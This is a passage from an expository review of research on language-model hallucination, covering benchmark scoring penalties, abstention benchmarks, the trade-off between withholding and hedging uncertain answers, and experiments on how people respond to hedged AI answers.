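In the initial stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid statement with the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that a model which would be bad at the sorting must also make errors when it writes:

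writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements for each plausible but wrong one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which they expect to be small after this stage. Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern and each has 364 wrong alternatives, so V/E is tiny. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be wrong about at least a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

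Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about such birthdays. But developers choose their training methods partly by benchmark results, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, though "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer containing errors.

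Their remedy is to choose a confidence level t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An abstention still scores 0. If a model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Answering scores better on average than declining when this is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. To get the best expected score, a model should therefore answer when its chance of being right is above t and decline when it is below.

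A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, as in the Omniscience Index, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. For a threshold of 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of their index could use a penalty of 0.5, so a model would benefit from answering whenever its confidence is above one third.

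The table applies four penalties to the 100-question example.

| Behaviour | No penalty | 1 (t = 0.5) | 3 (t = 0.75) | 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| Declines 30, 24 of them would-be errors | 54 | 38 | 6 | −90 |
| Declines 30 at random | 42 | 14 | −42 | −210 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, answering everything is best. With a penalty of 1 or 3, the well-placed abstentions score highest. With a penalty of 9, the model should give only its safest answers, and 30 abstentions are far too few.

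The table also shows that a penalized score can rise just because a model declines more questions, even if it is no better at choosing which ones to decline. At a penalty of 3, declining at random beats answering everything by 18 points. Random declining helps whenever a model's overall accuracy is below the threshold, because its average answer then loses points.

Kalai and colleagues add two conditions that earlier penalties mostly lacked. First, the instructions should state the threshold and the penalty, because a model can't choose sensibly between guessing and declining without knowing how errors are scored. Second, the rule should apply to mainstream benchmarks, including coding tests, because a few specialized tests won't outweigh the many that reward guessing. AA-Omniscience doesn't fully meet either condition. It penalizes errors, but its prompt doesn't state the size of the penalty,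 and it is a specialized test.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the term behavioral calibration for a model that declines more questions as the stated threshold rises, and declines the ones where its chance of being right is below that threshold. A tester could check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds. At a threshold of 0, the model is told to make its best guess, which supplies the forced answers an ordinary benchmark lacks. The tester could then fill in all four cells (answered or declined, right or wrong) for every other threshold. Among the questions a model answers at 0.5 but declines at 0.75, between 50% and 75% of its answers should be right.

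Pan and colleagues' four prompts come close to this test, but they describe the desired caution in words rather than numbers. Their models declined more questions when told to be careful, so it is easy to change how willing a model is to abstain. The Refusal Index stayed stable, which suggests that it is harder to change which questions the model declines. Stating a penalty in the prompt could help a model decline the right number of questions, but a model that is 90% confident of answers it gets right 60% of the time would still answer them at a threshold of 0.75 and lose points. Using the penalty as a reward during training might improve which questions the model declines, because it would get feedback on which of its guesses were wrong.

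### Questions that have no good answer

Models also need to decline some questions for reasons other than their own ignorance. The three questions in this table call for different replies.

| Question | Suitable reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the screenplay of *The Dress*? | "I don't know" | The model lacks a fact that others have |
| How long did Harold Pinter take to write *The Dress*? | "This can't be answered" | The premise is false |
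| What is the screenwriter's home address? | "I can't share that" | A privacy rule forbids it |

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions like the one about Pinter, drawn from 20 datasets. Some of the questions have no known answer, leave out necessary details, or contain false premises. Others depend on subjective interpretation or ask for information that has gone out of date.

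This design needs no forced answers, because the label on each question determines whether the model should decline. The columns of the table become "has no good answer" and "has a good answer", and a tester can compute precision, recall and phi from a single run. But these numbers measure whether the model declines questions that have no good answer, not whether it declines questions it would get wrong. A model could recognize every false premise and still invent the screenwriter of an obscure film, or admit that it doesn't know who wrote the film and still accept the claim that Pinter did.

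Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which developers train these models on most directly. A likely explanation follows from Kalai and colleagues' argument. If every training problem has a solution and only the solution earns a reward, training gives a model no incentive to report that a problem can't be solved.

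This finding is consistent with the evidence from Yoon and colleagues that reasoning models state better calibrated confidence in their answers. The questions in that study had answers, so longer reasoning could help a model judge which of several candidates was right. When a question is unanswerable, the model has to reject every candidate, and further reasoning may only produce a more elaborate wrong answer.

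Models may detect that a question is unanswerable without saying so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), a follow-up to *AbstentionBench* published two months later, found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain. The paper also proposed a way to improve abstention while the model is running. If the model already has the information, this failure resembles GPT-5's in the hedging tests by Tao and colleagues, where its confidence scores were informative but its wording was not.

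The open models that Sadi and colleagues tested in 2026 likewise guessed on most questions with a missing detail.

Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that recognizing an unanswerable question is a separate skill. Across five open models, the Refusal Index averaged 0.48 on questions from Wikipedia and 0.56 on questions that came with a text containing a misleading claim. It averaged only 0.32 when the text lacked the answer and 0.24 when documents contradicted each other. The index requires some questions with right answers, so the researchers mixed an equal number of Wikipedia questions into those last two tests, and the figures partly reflect ordinary knowledge. The ranking of models also changed between tests. Llama 3.1 70B did best with misleading texts, at 0.70, but Mistral Large did best when the answer was missing, at 0.52 against Llama's 0.31.

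### Sorting the reasons for declining

Benchmarks often put different kinds of non-answers in one category. SimpleQA's grader counts "I don't know", a request to specify which Obama the user means, and a suggestion to search the internet as not attempted. AA-Omniscience does the same for refusals, empty replies and requests for more context.

The two benchmarks also differ in what they count as declining rather than guessing. In one example, AA-Omniscience's grading instructions count a reply as declined when the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers. SimpleQA's instructions count a similar reply, which offers several possible sets of names for Obama's children, as incorrect. A model that often hedges this way could therefore seem to abstain often on AA-Omniscience and guess often on SimpleQA.

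Refusals on policy grounds can distort the results most, because the model may know the answer. Suppose all six of the answerable questions that the example model declined involved private information. They would lower its precision to 0.80, even though they aren't evidence of how well it judges its own knowledge. Without them, every abstention is on a question the model would have gotten wrong, so precision is 1.00 and phi rises from 0.53 to 0.68. Pan and colleagues exclude such refusals from the scope of their index. A forced pass would also work badly for these questions, since a model that refuses for policy reasons will probably refuse again, and their method would then count the refusal as an error the model had avoided.

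Safety filters also complicate published scores. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1, it used a setting that sends requests flagged by the filter to another Claude model, which wrote about 4% of the output across all the benchmarks. This setting keeps some policy refusals from being counted as declined questions, but a few of the answers and abstentions credited to Fable 5.1 may come from the other model.

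A tester can deal with most of these problems by labelling why the model declined each question before computing anything. Admissions of ignorance belong in the table of would-be errors. Testing replies that reject the question requires a test set that labels which questions are answerable, and policy refusals should be checked against the policy.

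## Withholding an answer or hedging it: what each costs

If a model could tell exactly which of its answers were wrong, it could withhold those, state the rest plainly and never hedge. Real models can't do this, so any policy of declining doubtful questions also withholds some right answers. Yona and colleagues (2026) call this loss a utility tax and argue that models should avoid it by hedging uncertain answers instead of withholding them.

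### The price of fewer errors

To show how large the tax can be, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew a confidence score for each answer. Right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped a lot (AUROC 0.71). They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so any remaining problem had to come from the overlap.

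They used these scores to draw a utility-error curve. The tester picks a cut-off and withholds every answer whose confidence falls below it. Utility is the share of all questions that the model still answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers wrongly. As the cut-off rises, utility falls from 75% to zero and the error rate falls from 25% to zero.

In the simulation, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant dropping 52% of the right answers. The table gives other points on the curve, calculated from the distributions in the paper's appendix. The calculated loss at a 5% error rate is slightly higher, at 54%.

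| Error rate, out of all questions | Right answers lost | Share of the remaining answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 4% | 22% |
| 15% | 13% | 19% |
| 10% | 29% | 16% |
| 5% | 54% | 13% |
| 1% | 85% | 8% |

Withholding the lowest-scoring answers removes the first errors while losing few right answers, because most of those answers are wrong. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 5% means withholding another quarter of the right answers.

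The last column shows that a "5% error rate" is less strict than it sounds. Declined questions still count in the total, so about one in eight of the answers a user sees is wrong. To reduce that to one in twenty, the simulated model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers. On the paper's measure, the model could also reach 5% by declining 80% of questions at random. It would then withhold 80% of its right answers, 28 percentage points more than when it uses confidence scores to choose which questions to decline.

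The loss shrinks as a model gets better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Yona and colleagues estimate it at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only for an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

### What calibration error and AUROC leave out

The simulated model has almost no calibration error and still loses half its right answers, so calibration error doesn't measure this loss. AUROC is more informative, but two models with the same AUROC can lose very different numbers of right answers. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 75 right.

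| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-confidence answers | 50, of which 45 are right | 90, of which 75 are right |
| Lower-confidence answers | 50, of which 30 are right | 10, of which none are right |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Right answers lost to reach 15 errors | 15 | 0 |
| Right answers lost to reach 5 errors | 30 | 50 |

Model E's confidence identifies ten of its errors with certainty but gives no information about the other fifteen. It is better than the other model for a user who can tolerate 15 errors, but worse if the user can tolerate only 5. The two curves show this difference, but AUROC and calibration error don't.

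The curve also shows whether a developer reduced hallucinations only by making a model decline more often. In that case, the model just moves to another point on its old curve. Yona and colleagues ask for evidence that a method gives higher utility at the same error rate.

### Newer AUROC values

Yona and colleagues give a range of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions, drawn from papers published in 2024 and 2025. One paper found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, and another found 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when it wrote biographies.

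Some results from 2026 fall in or below the same range. In *AB-RAG* (2026), which tested question answering with retrieved documents, a measure of the model's certainty scored 0.61 for a small Qwen model and about 0.77 for a closed model. Values were higher, from 0.78 to 0.90, in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), which tested six decision models using the probability each gave to its chosen option. One of them, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, scored 0.895. With a cut-off of 0.90 on its probability for the chosen option, it would answer 979 of the 1,271 questions and get 26 wrong, or 2% of all questions. It would withhold at most 24% of its right answers.

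That is a much better trade-off than in the simulation, but choosing from a list of options is easier than recalling an obscure name, so the model probably made far fewer errors to begin with. The trade-off depends on the task even for closely related models. When *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol to spot hallucinations, their errors were most common at the highest confidence levels, where a confidence cut-off would not remove them.

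The mix of questions can also inflate AUROC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. For the easy question, nine answers are right and all ten have a confidence of 1. For the hard question, one answer is right and all ten have a confidence of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. These confidence scores help in deciding which question to decline, but not in picking the right answer to either.

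### Counting only confident errors

Yona and colleagues propose defining a hallucination as a confident error, wrong information given without a suitable qualification. Suppose a model has a calibrated confidence of 60% in each of a group of answers. It would have to withhold all of them to avoid giving the 40% that are wrong. If it hedges instead, the reader gets all the answers, including the 60% that are right, with a warning that any of them may be wrong.

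Applied to 100 questions from the simulation, a cut-off that allows five errors would sort the answers like this:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 36 | 5 |
| Declined or hedged | 39 | 20 |

Declining withholds all 59 answers in the bottom row. Hedging passes them on, and 66% of them are right.

The hedges give readers no more information than the cut-off did, so the conflict between trust and utility remains, although Yona and colleagues write that it "dissolves" under their definition. Readers still lose the same 39 right answers if they ignore every hedged answer, or accept the same 20 errors if they believe them all. Hedging does let readers make this choice instead of the developer, which helps if they have different needs or can check an answer. If a right answer is worth 1 point, checking all 59 is worthwhile if each check deducts less than 0.66 points. If nobody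 checks and everyone acts on the answers, hedging is better than declining only if each error deducts less than about 2 points. Graded hedges would do somewhat better, since readers could act on the more confident answers and ignore the rest.

Hedging also requires a better confidence signal than declining does. A cut-off for declining uses only the order of the scores, so a tester can set it correctly even if every score is too high. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.81 but an expected calibration error of 0.33 because it was badly overconfident. Its scores could still help choose which questions to decline, but hedges that matched them would make its answers sound more reliable than they are.

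### Objections to the proposal

Some researchers think models already represent internally whether a statement is true, and that better probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) will be able to extract it. If so, models could decline to answer only when they would be wrong. Yona and colleagues reply that this requires a single representation of truth that works for the whole range of obscure facts. They doubt there is one, because existing probes generalize poorly. They also cite a finding that training models to confess intentional violations of safety rules didn't carry over to hallucinations.

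However, the objection doesn't depend on such a strong assumption. By the paper's figures, a probe that raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 would nearly halve the loss of right answers, even if it didn't find a universal sign of truth. Better probes would also improve hedges, so the two lines of work don't really conflict. Yona and colleagues present hedging as a complement to teaching models more facts.

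Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal does not cover creative tasks, and that a hedge in a long answer can apply to a single date or line of code. These limits would make hedges less annoying, but they don't show that users want them.

A hedged error can still mislead people. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that people accepted 34% of the system's wrong turns even when the researchers used the answer key to hedge every one. Faithful hedging also doesn't flag the errors a model makes with confidence.

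The new definition could also lower the number of reported hallucinations without helping anyone. In the simulated example it reduces the count from 25 to 5, although the model still gives all 25 wrong answers. A model that hedged everything would be counted as having no hallucinations. Yona and colleagues rule this out by requiring hedges to match the model's confidence, but a count of confident errors doesn't check for that. The open models tested by Sadi and colleagues hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The new definition would remove about a quarter of their errors from the count, even though their hedges only weakly indicated which answers were wrong.

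Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for the same definition and propose, as a partial remedy, that papers report expressions of uncertainty separately from confident errors. This would show whether a lower hallucination count came from better answers or more hedging. They also divide confident errors into those that rewording the question can fix and those it can't. Their audit of 91 papers on hallucination found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that papers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

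When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detection methods flagged uncertain responses more often than confident errors. A detector can therefore look successful on a test that mixes the two, because it catches answers that already carry a warning.

But their labelling rule classifies questions rather than single replies. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer without hedging, then says "I don't know" to one rewording of the question and answers the others incorrectly. Under the rule, this counts as expressed uncertainty, although the user who asked the original question saw a confident error. If the model instead says "I don't know" at first and then answers a rewording correctly, the case counts as a hallucination under the formal definition. A tester who wants to know what users saw should label the original reply by itself.

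### Giving a less specific answer

A model can also make its answer vaguer. If it is unsure whether a bridge opened in 1961 or 1962, it can say "the 1960s" without any hedge. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, developed a way to choose how vague the answer should be. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 100 times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing and count each group.
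3. Start with the most common answer and add the groups closest to it in meaning, until the set covers a chosen share of the 100 answers.
4. Have another model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and, as far as possible, none of the others.
5. Use questions with known answers to find how large the share must be to reach a target error rate.

Suppose the model gives 1961 in 45 of 100 answers, 1962 in 20, 1964 in 15 and 1971 in 20. The answer "1961" covers 45% of them. Adding 1962 and 1964 raises coverage to 80%, and the claim becomes "in the early 1960s". The year 1971 is as common as 1962, but including it would make the claim much vaguer.

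In the fourth step, the prompt presents the set as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. Without this framing, the rewriting model often left out answers it could identify as false, so the claim no longer represented the first model's beliefs. One author checked 53 rewritten claims by marking which sampled answers fitted each claim. These matched the intended sets with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91.

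The last step uses a statistical method called Learn-Then-Test, which provides a guarantee of this form:

Pr(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

If ε is 0.3 and α is 0.1, for example, there is at least a 90% chance that the calibration step picks a setting with an error rate of 30% or less. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, not any single answer, and it holds only for new questions that resemble the calibration questions.

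Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA and Natural Questions, with GPT-4o as the rewriter. Accuracy rose steadily as the claims became vaguer and stayed close to the guaranteed minimum. On SimpleQA, Llama's accuracy eventually exceeded GPT-4o's 38.2%, though GPT-4o's score was for exact answers. The guaranteed accuracy was still low, because even the strictest target on SimpleQA allowed an error rate of 55%.

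They also compared the method with declining the questions where the model's most common answer had the least support. Vaguer answers did much better on SimpleQA, while the accuracy gained from declining became unstable when the model declined most questions. But the comparison matches the share of questions declined with the share of sampled answers that a claim covers. Because these are different quantities, the comparison doesn't show which method gives the reader more information.

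The grading is also very lenient on vague answers. Under the instructions, "Somebody wrote it" is an acceptable answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured informativeness separately, by how hard each claim was to predict from the question, and found that informativeness fell steadily as accuracy rose. When they just told Llama to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", so the full procedure controls vagueness better than a plain instruction.

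Some of the results are still of little use. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kiev, which was wrong. The vaguest version was correct but said only that she was born in a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine. To avoid sampling 100 answers each time, the researchers also trained Llama to do the rewriting directly. At a middle setting, it sensibly reduced a man's exact date of birth to the year 1994, but at a higher one it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

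This approach suits long answers, because declining to write a whole biography over one doubtful date would also withhold the rest of the information. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split an answer into single claims and had the model state its confidence in each. For a doubtful claim, the model wrote a series of increasingly vague versions, with deletion as the last option, and kept the most specific one that passed the confidence cut-off.

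They measure how much a claim tells the reader by how far it narrows the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that type)

Wikidata, an online database of facts, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the London claim keeps none.

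This measure let them draw curves like the utility-error curve, but with retained information instead of right answers. Making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them lowered the average error along the curve by 21% on biographies and 13% on questions from many subjects. For GPT-5.2 on biographies, it fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Much of the benefit came from revising claims one at a time. When the model could revise each doubtful claim freely, without writing the series of versions, it did only 7% to 8% worse on average. The method depends on the model's stated confidence, so a false claim stated with high confidence stays in.

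### When declining is the better choice

Declining to answer is better than hedging when software uses the answer and no person reads the wording. A tax program, for example, would put the same figure into its next calculation whether the model returned "probably $4,200" or "$4,200". *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested a similar setting, in which a model had to return either a tax liability or an empty value. The model declined when facts were missing, but when the researchers inserted a contradiction into a case, it returned the original answer 63% to 76% of the time. Adding a separate call that checked for contradictions and could block the answer raised the share of these cases declined to between 70% and 83%, and reduced accuracy on ordinary cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

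Software could use a numerical confidence score instead, but it would still need a threshold for acting on the answer. Telling the model the threshold may not be enough. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share of questions that open models declined by less than one percentage point. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised that share from 20% to 91%. The reply format affected how often the models abstained far more than the stated threshold did, so it seems safer to apply the threshold outside the model.

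Declining is also better when errors are very harmful and the user can't check the answer before acting, as with a drug dose in an emergency. If the model is wrong more often than right, declining can be better even when errors are less harmful. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored eight older models on SimpleQA with a penalty of one point per error, and all eight scored lower than a model that declined every question. A vaguer answer avoids this problem only if it is precise enough for the task. "The 1960s" is enough for a reader who wants to know whether a bridge is older than a nearby motorway, but not for a form that requires a year.

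An agent with a search tool can look up an answer that it would otherwise withhold or hedge. Yona and colleagues argue that access to search makes awareness of uncertainty more important, because the agent has to decide when to search and how much to trust the results. An overconfident agent will skip searches it needs, and one that always searches will waste time on questions it could have answered correctly without searching.

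## How people respond to hedged answers

When a model hedges a doubtful answer, the reader must decide what to do with it. Hedging is therefore useful only if readers treat hedged answers differently from unhedged ones. Researchers have measured readers' reactions in four ways.

Suppose an assistant replies, "I think Harold Pinter wrote it." Researchers can measure stated trust by asking users how much they trust the reply or the assistant. They can measure preference by asking raters to choose the better of this reply and a differently worded one. They can measure reliance by checking whether users go on to give "Pinter" as their own answer. Reliance is appropriate when users adopt right answers and reject wrong ones. Adopting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

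Users can say they trust a model more, prefer it more and rely on it more, even while they make more mistakes. In an invented example, a user sees 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| Wording | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | Overall reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Hedges on every answer | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| Hedges mostly on wrong answers | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 70% |

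A good hedge lowers trust in wrong answers without lowering trust in right ones. Hedging every answer prevents 6 errors but also stops the user from relying on 14 right answers. Hedging mostly the wrong answers prevents 17 errors and stops the user from relying on only 3 right ones. Both policies reduce reliance by 20 answers, so researchers who reported only overall reliance couldn't distinguish them. If they counted more trust as success, they would favor having no hedges.

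### Hedges on medical answers

In one experiment, hedges made people less willing to use a system but more likely to get the right answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth group worked without AI. The answers were lightly edited responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. Everyone could also search the internet.

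One group saw no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", on half the answers. The last saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", also on half. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
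| Same final answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

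First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, almost entirely on questions the AI got wrong. They also made people less willing to use the system, so a company that chose its wording by customers' willingness to return would have rejected the version that helped them most. People's belief that the system was trustworthy hardly changed, so two measures of trust from the same questionnaire gave different results.

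People in the "No AI" column never saw the AI's answers but still gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time, so an agreement rate of 80.9% doesn't mean that people relied on the AI for four answers in five.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters, because only first-person hedges had significant effects when they compared whole groups. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. When the system hedged a wrong answer, the two groups did similarly well, with people answering correctly 52.0% of the time after first-person hedges and 48.0% after impersonal ones. The gap was larger when the system gave a wrong answer without hedging, where the first-person group got 43.6% right and the impersonal group 32.8%. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, including the answers it didn't hedge.

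Some people responded to hedges by checking the answer. In the first-person group, 34.1% said they had searched the internet when the answer was hedged, compared with 23.0% when it wasn't. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people in the hedged groups thought it had been unable to answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought it was trying to seem human or avoid liability, and someone who sees a hedge as a legal disclaimer has little reason to check the answer.

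### What random hedges would do to a better system

The hedges in this experiment improved accuracy even though the researchers placed them at random. The AI was wrong half the time, so almost any extra caution helped. The same caution could hurt people who use a more accurate system.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of where the benefit ends. When the AI was wrong, adding an impersonal hedge raised the share of correct final answers from 32.8% to 48.0%, a gain of 15.2 points. When the AI was right, it lowered the share from 94.8% to 83.1%, a loss of 11.7 points. If the AI is right a share *a* of the time, hedging an answer at random changes a person's expected accuracy by:

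change = (1 − a) × 15.2 − a × 11.7

This change is zero when *a* is 15.2/(15.2 + 11.7), or about 57%. For first-person hedges, the gain was 8.4 points and the loss was 3.7, so the change is zero at about 69%. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that random hedges of either kind would make people less accurate with a system that is right on more than about 70% of such questions.

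The same figures show roughly how much the placement of hedges could matter. The table averages the results for right and wrong AI answers, assuming people would respond to each hedge as they did in the experiment.

| Answers with a hedge | First-person | Impersonal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 64% |
| All | 71% | 66% |
| Only the wrong ones | 72% | 71% |
| Only the right ones | 66% | 58% |

Even perfectly placed hedges would only bring people to about the level of the group without AI, which averaged 71% on this basis. But people might pay more attention to hedges that proved reliable. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Radensky and colleagues in which a music recommender's accurate confidence signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance.

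Hedges can also appear to affect reliance much more in a simpler task. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested different phrases in a simulated trivia task that didn't use real model answers. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time after "I am certain it's". Reliance also differed between similar phrases, from 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" to 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's".

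By contrast, people still agreed with the AI on more than 70% of the hedged medical answers. Part of the difference is that people can reach the same yes-or-no answer by themselves. The medical answers also came with an explanation and links, which may have reassured people despite the hedge. The hedging phrase has more influence when people have no other information.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

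Steyvers and colleagues found that readers of ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They also tested the effects of hedges and length. Each of their 301 participants estimated how likely each of 40 answers was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence.

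Some participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. Others saw explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones between 24 and 34. The shortest version gave only the hedge and the answer, in about nine words.

Participants gave the lowest probabilities after "I am not sure" and the highest after "I am sure". They also gave higher probabilities when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their judgments had an average AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the hedge and the answer. A model could therefore weaken the effect of its own hedge by following it with a long explanation.

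*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025), which shares some authors with the medical study, found a similar problem in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources they could check or when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. For each question, they kept only the ratings from participants who had seen the matching wording. With GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of the "I am not sure" wording when the model's probability for its answer was 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" when it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" when it was higher.

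| | Model's own probabilities | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

When the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' judgments were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, three simple phrases closed at least half of the gap in AUROC between the readers and the model.

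However, no participant used a model whose wording matched its confidence. They saw hedges that the researchers had assigned without regard to the model's confidence, and the researchers matched the two afterwards. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings, which probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be with new readers. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.65 and the calibration error was 0.20, still better than with ordinary explanations.

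The modified explanations sometimes differed in more than their hedges. To produce an unsure version, the researchers prompted the model to explain why it was not sure of its answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure the answer was A, then ended by giving D as the correct answer. Another experiment, with 81 people, avoided some of these differences by having the models rewrite their ordinary explanations in a more confident or less confident tone. It gave similar results, with AUROC values of 0.68 and 0.69.

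### Better judgment without better answers

Matched wording improved people's judgment of the models but did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

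Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to participants' lack of independent knowledge. Someone who correctly doubts the answer about colliding carts still has to know some physics to find a better one. Participants were told to use only their own knowledge and the model's response, and they had to choose an answer to every question.

Participants in the medical study could search the internet, and 92.9% of those without AI said they had done so. This may be why hedges raised participants' accuracy. Whether a hedge improves a decision depends partly on what else the person can do, such as look up the answer, ask an expert or leave the question open. If an experiment offers none of these options, hedges may not change decisions even when readers understand them.

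### Confidence labels beside the answer

An interface can also show confidence outside the answer, for example as a label underneath it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied these factuality indicators through interviews, a survey and an experiment. An indicator leaves the text of the answer unchanged and usually rates the whole answer, whereas a hedge can apply to a single claim.

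The researchers interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Someone who reads confidence this way could rely too much on an answer marked "85%", even if that number is well calibrated.

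In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 59% said the same about everyday information. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often looked for information online or reviewed the sources provided.

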